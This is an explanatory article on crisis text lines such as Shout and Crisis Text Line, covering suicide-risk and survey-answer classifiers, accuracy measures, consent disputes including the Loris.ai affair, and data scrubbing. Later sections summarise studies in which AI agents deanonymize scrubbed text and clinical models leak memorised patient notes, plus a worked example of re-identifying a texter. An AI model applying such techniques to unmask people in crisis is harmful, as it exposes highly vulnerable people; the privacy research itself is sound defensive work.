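# Predicting suicide risk and survey answers from crisis text line conversations: methods, accuracy, consent and harm

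## What a crisis text line records and what is predicted from it

A crisis text line is a service that people in mental or emotional distress can contact by text message or web chat. A trained volunteer usually replies to the person seeking help, called the texter, though some services employ paid counsellors. Because conversations are written, the service has a full transcript of each one, and the largest services have collected millions. Researchers use these transcripts to train classifiers, computer models that assign a text to a category such as higher or lower suicide risk. A classifier is trained on past conversations that already have a label, meaning the correct answer for the model to learn, such as the volunteer's own judgement of the risk.

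One of the earliest and most detailed attempts at prediction used conversations from Shout, a free, 24-hour text line for anyone in the UK. The charity Mental Health Innovations launched Shout publicly in May 2019 after a year-long pilot, modelling it on Crisis Text Line in the United States, according to Shout's *FAQ*. Shout says it has held more than 3 million conversations with 1.2 million people and takes around 2,000 a day. In 2020 Daniel Cahn, then a master's student at Imperial College London, trained a model on the first two years of conversations. Cahn's thesis, *DeepHelp* (2021), covers suicide risk, the success of the conversation, and the texter's age, gender and other characteristics. A journal version, *Novel application of deep learning to evaluate conversations*, followed in November 2024.

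### One conversation, from the first text to the survey

Someone who texts "Shout" to 85258 receives four automated messages before reaching a volunteer, according to Shout's page for new texters. They include a question about what is troubling the texter and links to Shout's *Terms of Service* and privacy notice. People disagree about whether a link sent to someone in crisis can secure real consent to later research.

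Leah replies that she cannot cope with university and sometimes wishes she could disappear. Shout's privacy notice of June 2026 states that the service uses technology from Crisis Text Line to analyse what people first write, so that it can answer those most at risk sooner. Shout therefore estimates Leah's risk, which affects how long she will wait, before a volunteer has seen her message. The service aims to connect everybody within five minutes, but evenings and nights are its busiest time and Sunday evenings tend to be busier still. Some texters have fallen asleep by the time a volunteer is free, and their transcripts contain little except the automated messages.

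Tom, the volunteer who picks up Leah's conversation, sees her messages on a web platform but not her phone number, which the service keeps. He is trained to follow five stages: build rapport, explore the problem, identify a goal, discover next steps and end the conversation. Pop-up reminders appear on his screen, for example when he should be wrapping up.

Because Leah mentioned disappearing, Tom must assess her suicide risk. He uses the risk ladder, four questions in a fixed order: whether the texter has thoughts of suicide, a plan, the means to carry it out, and a timeframe. He moves to the next question only if the answer is yes. Volunteers learn to ask directly and to clarify vague replies before moving on, but they can skip a question the texter has already answered. Leah says she has had thoughts of suicide but has no plan, so Tom doesn't ask about means or timeframe.

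A clinical supervisor oversees the whole conversation and others running at the same time, and can send Tom comments or take over. If Leah had been at imminent risk and she and Tom had been unable to agree on a safety plan, a clinician might have passed her details to the police or an ambulance service, with or without her agreement. Mental Health Innovations puts the number of texters at imminent risk whom it refers to emergency services at 1–2%, which probably means 1–2% of all texters.

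Conversations typically last 45 to 60 minutes. Leah agrees to ring her sister in the morning and to see her GP, and Tom says goodbye. If she had stopped replying, he would have checked after a few minutes whether she wanted to carry on, and eventually closed the conversation. Shout's *Case study 1* traces some complaints about abrupt endings to this routine, because people used to texting friends on and off do not expect a time limit. A researcher who later reads such a transcript finds that it just stops. The texter may have felt better, given up on the service or lost her signal.

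Two questionnaires follow. Tom fills in the volunteer report, a short form with six parts. He ticks the issues that came up from a list of 15. Because he ticks "suicide", he also gets four boxes for the rungs of the risk ladder, and he ticks the first. If he had ticked "self-harm", he would have had to record whether it was in progress. He then writes down the coping plan Leah agreed to and any further services he pointed her towards. Finally, he records how he is feeling, from "I'm good!" to "Upset".

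Leah receives a link to the texter survey. In the years Cahn studied, the survey had roughly 25 questions, all optional. The first is whether she found the conversation helpful and, if so, how helpful on a scale from 1 to 5. Other questions cover whether she now feels more or less hopeful, alone or suicidal, and whether she believes her volunteer was genuinely concerned for her. The survey then covers her age, gender, sexual orientation, race, disability and military service. Like about nine in ten texters, Leah answers none of the questions.

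### The Shout dataset

Cahn used a snapshot of 271,445 conversations from 12 February 2018 to 3 April 2020, containing 10,809,178 messages, or about 40 per conversation. *Listening to Mental Health Crisis Needs at Scale* (Liu, Peach and colleagues, 2021) used the same snapshot. Each message has a timestamp and a label showing whether the texter, a volunteer, a supervisor or the automatic system sent it. The snapshot ends less than two weeks into the UK's first Covid lockdown and contains under a tenth of the conversations Shout has now had. It also includes the pilot phase, with some test messages from staff.

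An entry from the volunteer report is available for 96.9% of conversations, but an answer to the first question of the texter survey is available for only 10.2%. Liu and colleagues give a higher figure of 13.75% for completed surveys, and Ralton, in *Can artificial intelligence improve mental health support services?*, reports that around 20% of texters complete the survey. These figures may differ partly because each author counts something different. For example, Shout asks each texter the demographic questions only once, so Cahn copied the answers to every other conversation from the same phone number. As a result, more conversations have a known age than have a new survey response.

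Models of suicide risk have plenty of labels to learn from, but volunteers assign those labels in the few minutes after a hard conversation, and their quality is open to question. Models of helpfulness or age learn from texters' own survey answers, which only a minority of texters provide.

The researchers also excluded some conversations because of their length. Lengths fall into two clusters, one of very short exchanges and one of ordinary conversations. Cahn dropped everything under 1,200 characters, which removed 30.47% of conversations, and the longest 1.14%, leaving a little over two thirds. This was sensible in part because many short exchanges come from people who want to check that the service is free and that a real person is there, or who want to vent in a few lines without a reply. But in the very long conversations, the texter is often at high risk and the volunteer is trying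 to keep them engaged, sometimes for hours. The accuracy figures from this dataset therefore describe ordinary, completed conversations and are weaker evidence about very short or very long ones.

### Three uses for a prediction

Nobody in this work proposes replacing Tom with a machine. The charity Mental Health Innovations states in *Case study 2* that Shout does not use AI to carry out conversations. The predictions are for the people around the conversation, and Cahn sets out three uses for them.

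One use is to flag a conversation while it is still running. If Leah's messages pointed to high risk and Tom had not started on the risk ladder, a prompt could remind him, and the system could alert a supervisor if it found signs of risk on all four rungs. This use has the most at stake, but Cahn's main model cannot do it as it stands. It processes finished conversations, using later messages to interpret earlier ones, whereas a live model has only what the texter has written so far. Cahn suggests a different kind of model for live use and expects it to be less accurate.

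Another use of prediction is to choose finished conversations for review. Supervisors and coaches can read only a small fraction of what volunteers write, and in 2020 they read either conversations that volunteers had put forward or a random selection. A classifier could pick out conversations where the volunteer seems to have missed risk or the texter was probably dissatisfied. Shout now does something similar for one complaint, that the volunteer sounded like a robot. Its analysts measured how closely volunteers' replies matched the example messages on the platform, and found that the closer the match, the more likely texters were to call the conversation robotic or unhelpful. They then built a tool that finds volunteers whose conversations regularly seem robotic. According to Mental Health Innovations' *AI at scale*, coaches read the conversations and decide whether the volunteer needs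 support. A wrong prediction wastes some of a coach's time, or leaves unread a poor conversation that would probably have gone unread anyway.

The remaining use is to describe texters as a group. Shout would like to know who its texters are and how many of them it helps, but its survey is an unreliable guide to both. Among respondents who stated a gender, 79.5% were female and 15.8% male, which could mean that few men text Shout or that men text but don't answer the survey. The charity's own staff warn about participation bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. Piwek, in *Listening to Shout user feedback at scale*, reports that 84% of texters who left written comments in 2024 and 2025 found their conversation helpful, but adds that satisfied texters may be more likely to leave feedback. Mental Health Innovations' *Mental health in the digital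 age* cautions that the survey may under-represent people at higher risk. A classifier trained on the answered surveys can predict the missing answers, and the service can add up the predictions. Wrong predictions about individuals have little effect on the total if they largely cancel out. If the model errs more in one direction, for instance because texters who skip the survey write differently from those who answer it, a larger dataset will not correct the error.

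### Other services with published studies

Researchers have worked with data from five other services, which differ in who answers and in what they record.

- Crisis Text Line, the US service on which Shout is modelled, has analysed over 57,000 conversations to predict whether texters felt that the person answering was genuinely concerned, as described in Crisis Text Line's *Spotlight on Genuine Concern in Text-based Crisis Conversations* (2024).
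- SafeUT, an app for Utah and neighbouring states, employs licensed or licence-eligible clinical social workers as counsellors; Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues (2023), in *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk*, used 5,992 of its conversations.
- Sahar, in Israel, runs a web chat with about 400 volunteers and has visitors state their age range and gender on entry, so nobody has to infer them; Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning*, studied 3,309 of its chats.
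- 113, the national suicide prevention service of the Netherlands, offers chat alongside its telephone line, and researchers have analysed the language of those chats.
- krisenchat, in Germany, serves young people; Thomas, Lucht and colleagues (2025), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction*, built a classifier for suicidality among its users, and Hornstein, Lueken and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction With Chat-Counseling at a 24/7 Chat Hotline for the Youth*, trained one on the feedback of 2,609 of them.

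### How to read the accuracy figures

These studies report accuracy in several ways, and the same classifier can score very well on one measure and poorly on another. All of the measures can be defined with one invented example. Suppose that 10 of 100 conversations are with texters labeled as being at higher risk, and that a classifier flags 12 of the 100.

| | Higher risk | Lower risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
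| Flagged | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 86 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

In an example with 100 conversations, 10 belong to the category the classifier is looking for, and the classifier flags 12, of which 8 are true cases. The base rate is the share of all conversations that belong to the category, here 10%. Sensitivity, which some papers call recall, is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, 86 of 90, or about 96%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are true cases, 8 of 12, or 67%. Precision matters to a supervisor who answers the alerts because it determines how many of them are false alarms. Sensitivity matters more to a texter in danger because it determines how likely the classifier is to flag their conversation.

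Plain accuracy, the share of all conversations that the classifier gets right, is 94% here, but a classifier that never flagged anybody would score 90%.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If only 1 texter in 100 were at higher risk, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the classifier would flag 8 of the 10 true cases in 1,000 conversations along with about 44 others, and precision would fall from 67% to roughly 15%. Base rates vary considerably with the service and the definition of a case, so a precision figure from one service cannot be applied to another. SafeUT's counsellors rated 14.7% of conversations as higher risk. In the Sahar study, 312 of 3,309 chats (9.4%) involved imminent risk, but the sample contained only chats with some suicide risk, so the share among all Sahar's visitors must be lower. At Shout, 37% of conversations relate to suicide, and a low single-digit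 percentage lead to emergency referrals.

Most classifiers give each conversation a score, and somebody chooses the threshold above which a conversation is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. The AUC (short for "area under the curve") does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random true case scores higher than a random non-case. The example has 10 × 90 = 900 pairs of a true case and a non-case, and if the true case has the higher score in 810 of them, the AUC is 0.90. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A classifier with a high AUC can still miss half the people at risk if its threshold is badly chosen.

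The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, does take the threshold into account. It is the correlation between the predicted and the true yes/no labels, and it uses all four cells of the table. Multiply the two cells that the classifier got right, subtract the product of the two it got wrong, and divide by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

(8 × 86 − 4 × 2) ÷ √(12 × 88 × 10 × 90) = 680 ÷ 975 ≈ 0.70

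Guessing gives an MCC of about 0, and perfect prediction gives 1. For the classifier that never flags anyone, the formula becomes 0 divided by 0, which researchers count as 0 by convention. That score describes the classifier's performance more fairly than its 90% accuracy does.

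## What texters are told and what they agree to

When Leah texted Shout, she received an automated message with links to the terms and the privacy notice, and carried on texting. Nobody asked her whether researchers could read her conversation. Shout and Crisis Text Line have both treated carrying on after such a message as agreement. In early 2022, Shout was publicly criticised for giving transcripts to university researchers after promising never to share them, and Crisis Text Line for giving them to a company it partly owned.

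### Shout's promise

Shout's website once told texters that individual conversations "cannot and will not ever be shared". The charity removed the promise in 2021. In February 2022 the Observer, a British Sunday newspaper, reported that despite this promise Shout had given researchers access to conversations for the Imperial College London study by Liu and colleagues.

The snapshot of conversations ends in April 2020, and the title page of Cahn's thesis is dated 4 September 2020. Researchers were therefore already working on the transcripts while the promise was still on the website, and every texter in the dataset had written to Shout before the promise disappeared. Many of them probably never saw it, but it misled the people most likely to look for it, those who worry about how a helpline treats their messages.

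In its defence, Shout says the researchers never saw anything that identified a texter. According to Liu and colleagues, the study had ethics approval, the charity removed names, phone numbers and addresses beforehand, and the researchers could open the data only on a secure server. In an explanation published on 23 February, Shout (2022) says that it shares anonymised data with "carefully selected academic partners" and that texters agree to its terms before the conversation starts.

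In the same statement, Shout says that researchers "cannot access complete conversations". This appears to conflict with the Imperial study, which classified full conversations using a model that could process almost all of them whole. Shout may have meant that a conversation is no longer complete once names and places are removed. Most texters would take the statement to mean that researchers see only extracts. The promise, as quoted, has no exception for conversations with the names removed.

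The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data regulator, does not appear to have published any conclusion about Shout, but it did rule on another suicide-prevention charity, Samaritans. In 2014 Samaritans launched Radar, an app that scanned the tweets of people its user followed and emailed the user if it found worrying phrases. The ICO found that Samaritans had failed to comply with data protection law, according to the blog Information Rights and Wrongs, in *ICO* (2015). So good intentions don't exempt a charity from that law, even when the messages are public. The ruling is only a loose guide to Shout's case because Radar sent alerts about identifiable people, while the Imperial researchers worked on scrubbed text.

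### Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai

In 2016, Crisis Text Line called commercial use of its data "gross" on its FAQ page and ruled it out with the words "Never ever ever" (Electronic Privacy Information Center [EPIC], 2022). It also said on its website that year that it "will NEVER share data", but deleted the line in 2017, according to Vice's *Crisis Text Line and the Silicon Valleyfication of Everything* (2022).

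The fullest account of what happened next is *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (boyd, 2022), by danah boyd, a technology scholar on the board. According to boyd, volunteers kept reporting that their training helped them at work, and the founder, Nancy Lublin, saw that companies might pay for something similar. The board didn't want the distraction of running a business, so it let Lublin set up a separate for-profit company, Loris.ai, while keeping a significant share and the right to a board seat. Loris received controlled access to scrubbed conversations under an agreement modelled on the one for academic researchers. Some directors hoped for income, as the board was turning down offers to buy the data outright. boyd voted in favour because if more people had a counsellor's skills, fewer might need a crisis line.

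Loris ended up selling customer service software. The BBC reported in *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* that by August 2021 Loris was offering to help agents understand a customer's sentiment and advertising that its product's intelligence came from analysing nearly 200 million messages. Politico published its investigation on 28 January 2022. According to Silicon Republic, Politico reported that Loris had pledged part of its revenue to Crisis Text Line and that the two had shared a chief executive for at least a year and a half.

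Over the weekend Crisis Text Line replied that its relationship with Loris had always been public and the data anonymous. On Monday 31 January Brendan Carr, a commissioner at the Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, wrote to Crisis Text Line asking it to end the arrangement. Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices* recounts that Crisis Text Line did so that evening. It also asked Loris to delete the data already shared.

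This changed little in practice. Loris had not accessed any data since the beginning of 2020, according to Crisis Text Line's *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service*, and by then it had built products from the conversations. Vice got no comment on whether Loris would keep selling them. Deleting a dataset does not change a model already trained on it. Shout runs on Crisis Text Line's software, but both services told the BBC that no UK data had gone to Loris.

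EPIC objected that the arrangement extracted commercial value from people's most vulnerable moments, and that neither scrubbing the data nor terms of service could fix this. Jennifer King, a privacy fellow at Stanford, told Politico that commercialising the data was different from using it to help other people. Neither criticism applies to Cahn's work or the Imperial study, and EPIC had supported Crisis Text Line's plans to share scrubbed data with academics. The complaint against Shout is that it broke a promise, and that its texters may never have agreed to any research.

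### Does texting on amount to consent?

Crisis Text Line told the BBC that its terms go out in an automatic reply to every first message and that "all texters consent" to them. Others disagree, including boyd, who defends most of the service's uses of data but writes that "A ToS is not consent" and assumed that nobody in crisis would read one. Leah received the links along with a question about what was troubling her. If she didn't open them, her next text is evidence that she wanted help, but not of what she thinks about research.

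She also couldn't refuse the research and still get help. Under Shout's terms of service, last updated in January 2026, anyone who doesn't agree to the terms may not use the service, and Crisis Text Line has the same rule for its privacy policy. This is the weakest part of the services' case and the easiest to fix, because they can help Leah without a researcher later reading her transcript.

King questioned whether texters, given their state of mind, had given "actual meaningful, emotional, fully understood consent", even if the service might have legal consent. People in crisis can still agree to some things. Volunteers, for example, routinely ask texters to agree to safety plans and take the answers seriously. But someone in distress can probably answer one short question without being able to weigh up a legal document, and may say yes to anything proposed by the person who is helping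 them.

The argument from the link is even weaker for children. Shout accepts texters of any age, and Liu and colleagues' model estimated that 4.35% of them were 13 or under, or roughly 8,000 to 12,000 conversations in the snapshot. Crisis Text Line's *Privacy Policy* states that the service is exempt from the US law on children's online privacy and encourages users "and their parents" to read the policy. A twelve-year-old texting about violence at home can hardly ask a parent to read it. She may well understand that the service learns from old conversations, but she is unlikely to foresee that a model might estimate whether she is autistic. The adults who run the service have to decide for her whether to allow that, and they should tell texters that they are making this decision.

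A better defence is that some uses are right even without consent. boyd argues that it would have been unethical not to use past conversations to train counsellors, since each texter benefits from what the service learned from earlier ones. That seems right for training and supervision, which are close to what the texter came for, but the argument weakens as the use moves further from that purpose. WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line's Data Sharing* asks whether you would keep texting if the first reply had said plainly that the conversation would help a for-profit subsidiary build customer-support tools. Many people would probably continue if told that university researchers might study the conversation, without names, to improve the service, but fewer would be comfortable if told that a computer would estimate their gender if they didn't state it.

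A defence based on better care also holds only if care improves. Shout's tool for spotting robotic replies is an example of such an improvement. The models in Cahn's thesis had not yet improved care when the journal version appeared in November 2024. Ralton reports that the team was still looking for funding to refine them and bring them into services.

Shout has largely stopped relying on consent. According to its privacy notice, consent was its only legal basis for using personal information until 6 November 2023. It now relies on its "legitimate interests" and, for sensitive details such as health, on "substantial public interest". Whether or not these bases are legally sound, they describe the situation more honestly, because they don't depend on Leah having made a choice. For people who texted earlier, Shout still relies on the consent they gave at the time. That includes everyone in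 Cahn's dataset, who consented only by continuing to text while the website promised that nobody would share their conversations.

### Other ways of asking

Researchers often write that they had no way to ask users for consent. *Changes in Mental State for Help-Seekers of Lifeline Australia’s Online Chat Service* gives the users' anonymity as the reason. Those users had received a general notice that the service might use their data for research, and an ethics committee approved the project. The University of Auckland's ethics committee waived written consent for *An Analysis of Young Clients' Communications About Their Suicidality*, which used messages from a text helpline.

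But an anonymous service can still ask for consent, even if it can't collect a signature. *Calling for Help* describes an anonymous German telephone line for medical staff, where counsellors asked each caller for permission to store the data and explained that refusing would bring no disadvantage. Only those who agreed entered the study. Health workers seeking support from peers may find such a question easier than Leah would, and a text line would have to ask it in an automated message to avoid taking up a volunteer's time. Opt-in has a larger drawback for the research: if the people at highest risk are the least likely to agree, the classifier will be trained on too few examples of the people it is most meant to identify.

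Both text lines instead let texters opt out by sending a code word, LOOFAH at Shout and DELETE at Crisis Text Line, which makes the service delete the conversation. This only helps people who know the word. In its early years, boyd writes, Crisis Text Line trained counsellors to explain the word to texters who asked. Sending the word also deletes more than some texters want. If Leah wants Shout to have a record of her last conversation when she next texts but doesn't want researchers to see it, she would have to write to the charity and object, because Shout has no code word for that. Both services could easily add a separate word for opting out of research and mention it in the first automated message.

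Another option is to ask for consent after the conversation, when the texter is calmer, and the texter survey is the obvious place to do it. Crisis Text Line may already ask there for permission to publish a texter's feedback, but it doesn't ask for consent for the transcript. However, most Shout texters never answer the survey. A message the next day might reach more of them, but somebody else might be holding the phone, and Shout promises in its terms that it never initiates contact.

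Finally, a service could put each proposed use to a panel of people who have used it. *Benefits and Harms of Large Language Models in Digital Mental Health* (2023) argues that training on crisis conversations without consent or "participatory involvement" leaves the people who produced the data with less control over it. A panel can't consent on Leah's behalf, and its members will be people who are now well enough to take part. But it works where individual consent fails, for children and for conversations that the service already holds. It might also have stopped Loris, which got past a board that included a specialist in technology ethics.

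A clear opt-out and a panel that can reject studies seem like a reasonable minimum for research meant to improve the service. Commercial use should require texters to opt in.

### What helpline users think

The best survey evidence comes from Australia. For *Consumer Perspectives on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology and Automation*, Ma, O'Riordan and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,300 adults by telephone and, through an online form, 553 people who had contacted Lifeline, the country's largest crisis line. They developed the questions with Lifeline and its advisory group of people with lived experience. In both groups, about a third of respondents would not support Lifeline using technology to collect information about individual users in order to tailor the service, for example AI that monitors callers and measures their distress. About a fifth would support it. Around half said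 they would be less likely to use Lifeline if it did this.

That last figure probably overstates the objection to data analysis, because most of those who gave a reason for staying away said they wanted to talk to a person and not a robot, even though the question began by explaining that there is always a real person on the other end. Privacy was the second most common reason, but far fewer people gave it. One help-seeker answered cautiously because they didn't know what information Lifeline would collect or what it would do with it. Another feared that software for detecting distress could lead to the police being sent to someone who only wanted a listener.

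The fieldwork ran from October 2019 to June 2020, before the Loris affair and before most people had used a chatbot. It excluded anyone under 18, and respondents aged 35 and over had roughly 50% higher odds of opposing the idea than younger adults. Texters of a service like Shout might therefore be less opposed, but nobody seems to have asked them. *Crisis-line workers' perspectives on AI in suicide prevention* studied Shout's volunteers, but it was about an imagined AI volunteer, not the use of transcripts. Shout could add a question to its own survey, although it would get answers only from texters who respond to surveys.

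### Answers for people who did not answer

Shout's privacy notice describes the texter survey as "entirely optional and based on your consent". Liu and colleagues trained a model on completed surveys and applied it to the whole dataset, including conversations with texters who had left the survey blank, to estimate how many texters were 13 or under, had an autism diagnosis or had a non-binary gender. For each conversation, the model therefore predicts an answer that the texter was free to withhold. Predicting suicide risk doesn't raise this problem in the same way, because volunteers provide the risk labels and assess risk as part of helping texters.

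A blank survey often isn't a refusal, but it isn't agreement either. Leah may have fallen asleep or never opened the link, and a texter waiting for an ambulance has other things to think about. A texter who opens the survey, rates the conversation and skips the question about gender is a different case. Shout's terms tell texters that they can skip any question they "do not feel comfortable answering", which makes skipping a way to decline. Telling the volunteer that they'd rather not say is another. A service that records who opened the survey can tell most of these cases apart.

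The source of a prediction also matters. Liu and colleagues looked at which words most influenced the predictions. For autism, these included "autistic" and "aspergers". For age, they included numbers up to 13, probably typed in reply to a volunteer who suspected that the texter was a child. These texters had disclosed the fact to get help, and using the disclosure for prediction puts it to a new use. For non-binary gender, the influential words included "trans", but also "gonna", "yeah" and "like". Using a person's style to infer something they may have decided to keep to themselves overrides a refusal more directly than reusing a disclosure does.

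The usual reply is that the predictions are used only to produce a total. The Imperial study published three percentages, and no texter was treated differently as a result. If Leah skipped a question because she didn't want a stranger to know the answer, the stranger can't learn anything about her from a percentage. The total may also do some good, for example if it leads the charity to train volunteers to support autistic texters.

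This reply is strong but incomplete. The model has to label each conversation to produce the total, and somebody can keep those labels and use them again. A classifier that counts children could just as easily flag them to a supervisor. That might be a good idea, but it is a different use and needs its own justification. Some people also object to the total itself, and adding up the predictions doesn't address their objection. A trans texter, for example, may not want to contribute to any statistic about trans people in crisis because others might use it in a political argument.

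When it is unclear why a texter didn't answer the survey, using the inferred answer only in aggregate largely excuses the inference, provided that the service deletes the individual labels once it has the total. If a texter clearly declined, the service should leave the conversation out. This brings back some of the participation bias that the model was meant to remove, but the bias is limited. Suppose a share *r* of texters declined, and the model correctly estimates that a share *p* of the rest belong to some group. The group's share among all texters must then lie between (1 − *r*)*p*, if none of those who declined belong to it, and (1 − *r*)*p* + *r*, if all of them do. With 2% declining and an estimate of 5%, the range is 4.9% to 6.9%, which is precise enough for most planning purposes.

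Other researchers have worked without filling in missing survey answers. *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations* (2016) studied what made conversations successful using only the 15,555 of 80,885 in which the texter had said afterwards whether they felt better. *Empath* (2026) examined 2,478 Crisis Text Line conversations about grief, all with texters who had identified themselves as Black or African American in the optional survey. The findings therefore describe only people who answer surveys. Lifeline in New Zealand went further and did not collect callers' age, gender or ethnicity, because these could identify them, according to *Predictors of Suicide Ideation and Attempt Planning in a Large Sample*. This protects callers well but leaves the service with little idea of whom it is failing to reach.

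### What the two services tell texters in 2026

Both services have rewritten their notices since 2022. Crisis Text Line added a bulleted summary and, on a September 2023 page titled *Your Digital Rights*, committed to making its terms and its uses of data "clear and easy" to understand. The current notices compare as follows.

| | Shout, 29 June 2026 | Crisis Text Line, 17 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
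| Sharing anonymised data | "with carefully selected partners (including academic partners)" | "with third parties for any reason" |
| Stated purpose | Research "and/or to help improve people’s lives across the UK" | Public health, improving or publicising the service, "or for any other reasons" |
| Keeping identifiable data | Up to 7 years after last contact | No longer than 7 years |
| Keeping anonymised data | Indefinitely | Indefinitely |
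| Deletion | Text LOOFAH | Text DELETE, but the service can't take back anonymised data it has already shared |
| Automated analysis of first messages | Yes, to prioritise those most at risk | Possible, to decide the order in which texters reach a volunteer |

Crisis Text Line's policy is clearly worded and very broad. It says the organization shares data with researchers through a formal process with contracts, but it would not prevent another arrangement like the one with Loris. Shout's wording is narrower, though it has become broader over time. In 2022 the charity referred to "academic partners", while its 2026 notice lists them as only one kind of partner. Neither organization's notice contains anything like the earlier promises.

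Texters are also unlikely to hear about later changes. Crisis Text Line's changes take effect as soon as it posts them. Shout posts changes to its privacy notice at least a month in advance, but it never contacts texters first, so somebody who texted once in 2019 will learn of a change only by checking the notice again.

Shout's notice shows that a service can explain an unfamiliar use of data in plain words. It tells texters that the charity has built a simulator in which volunteers practise with a "computer-generated pretend texter" trained on anonymised conversations. Neither service's notice says that a model may estimate answers to survey questions that a texter leaves blank.

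## Protecting the text and the facts inferred from it

Shout's case for letting researchers read conversations depends on the claim that nobody can tell who wrote them. To ensure this, the charity scrubs the text of details that could identify the texter. Scrubbing is worth doing, but it leaves in much of what makes a person recognisable and does little to stop a model from inferring facts the texter never stated.

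### How Shout scrubs a conversation

According to Liu and colleagues, the charity's software removes any text that matches a curated word list. In 2022 Shout said it removes names, addresses, cities, postcodes, places of work, email and web addresses, phone numbers and social media handles. Shout's published list of removed details doesn't include ages, dates, schools or diagnoses.

A word list misses some details because texters misspell names, use nicknames and describe places without naming them. Cahn spent significant time helping to improve the software, which suggests it still missed a fair amount in 2020. Researchers who found a leftover detail had to report it immediately so that staff could remove it by hand and check for the same mistake elsewhere. The researchers could open the data only on secure machines over secure connections, after training in data protection. These limits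 on access work even when the software misses something, so they probably protect texters more than a longer word list would.

Scrubbing can also remove too much, because many English names are also ordinary words. If the list contains Hope and Will, the invented message "I hope it will stop" becomes "I [removed] it [removed] stop", which removes a word needed to predict suicide risk. Cahn reports that over-scrubbing made the models less effective, and that removing first names made race and gender significantly harder to predict. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) points out that incorrect scrubbing of medical notes may even change clinically relevant facts. A longer list catches more names but also damages more sentences.

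Replacing names with invented ones, instead of blanking them out, keeps the sentences readable. It also helps protect any real name that is missed, because a reader can't easily tell it from the invented ones. The software in *TIDE 2.0* (2026) does this for identifiers in hospital notes.

A word list sometimes finds identifying details better than a more advanced tool does. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a trained model that found only 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, while dictionary tools found 97%. High scores can also be misleading. *Morpheus* (2026) discusses a language model that removed 99.2% of the identifying characters from 250 German clinical letters, but the test counted only names, dates of birth, patient numbers and addresses. *DialogPII* (2026) reports that tools built for documents work poorly on dialogue, so a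 text line has to test its tool on its own conversations.

### Recognising a texter without a name

Suppose Leah had told Tom that she is in her fourth year of veterinary medicine, that her brother died last winter and that she volunteers on a lifeboat crew. A word list would leave all of this in. Now suppose that there are 2 million students, of whom 1 in 200 studies veterinary medicine, and that 1 in 5 of those is in the fourth year. If 1 student in 500 lost a brother last winter and 1 in 1,000 crews a lifeboat, the expected number who match every detail is:

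2,000,000 × 1/200 × 1/5 × 1/500 × 1/1,000 = 0.004

Anyone who knows of one such student can be almost certain she is the texter. The multiplication assumes the details are independent, which is never quite true, but the result would have to be hundreds of times higher for a second match to be likely. A housemate or former partner would recognise Leah at once. A stranger might find her through a lifeboat station's website and a local news report about her brother.

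Privacy researchers call a dataset k-anonymous if every record shares its combination of identifying details with at least *k* − 1 others. Leah's conversation fails this test even for *k* = 2, and most long conversations probably would.

Until recently, a stranger who wanted to identify the person behind an anonymized text had to search by hand, which was rarely worth the effort. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent, a language model that can search the web by itself. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose identities they knew and removed the direct identifiers from their profiles. The agent named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, for $1 to $4 per profile. It also named 9 of 33 scientists from redacted interview transcripts, as far as the researchers could verify by hand.

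Conventional scrubbing offers limited protection against such agents. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people, so that they could check every answer. On a sample of 143 interviews, masking names and other named entities reduced the average success rate of 12 model configurations only from 75% to 62%. Wen and Li then trained a small model on records of earlier attacks to find revealing passages. Removing those passages cut the success rate to 35% and changed less than 3% of the text.

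These rates would overstate the risk for most texters. The Hacker News users had linked their accounts to LinkedIn, the people behind the artificial interviews had described themselves publicly on Reddit, and the sample of 143 contained only interviews that at least one model had already solved. Wen and Li verified 43 matches among 1,250 real interviews about work, or 3.4%. A fifteen-year-old who texts about her parents has probably left much less for a search engine to find, and the greater danger to her is somebody who already knows her.

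Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, tested an attack on hospital clinical notes that needs no web search. They scrubbed identifiers from the notes of about 170,000 New York patients and trained a small language model to predict six details, including sex, borough and type of insurance, from the remaining text. They then picked one person at random from everyone in the patient database who matched the predictions. At best this found the right patient 0.34% of the time, 37 times as often as guessing the most common value for each detail. The attacker needs a full patient list, so the rate doesn't carry over to a text line. More worrying, scrubbing lowered the AUC for predicting a patient's borough only from 0.83 to 0.78.

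Services should therefore assume that someone could still trace a scrubbed conversation to a person, and restrict access to it. Some already do more than Shout did. According to *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), a Lebanese helpline transcribed and redacted its recordings on site and released only the redacted text. *Empath* paraphrases the excerpts it publishes from Crisis Text Line, because a friend could recognise the writer from an exact quotation.

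### Models that repeat their training text

A language model can learn some passages of its training text so well that it reproduces them, which is called memorisation. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) found that memorisation rose consistently after further training on clinical data and could increase early in training.

Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, trained a model on 378,035 clinical notes without removing patients' names, then tested what outsiders could extract depending on what they already knew about a patient. Someone who knew only public facts, such as age and occupation, could extract almost no original text and infer diagnoses no better than chance. Someone who knew the patient's name, date of birth, last visit, doctor and practice could make the model reproduce text from the patient's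 notes in 95.9% of attempts. The output could also be used to infer whether a patient had had an abortion (AUC 0.91) or had HIV (AUC 0.82).

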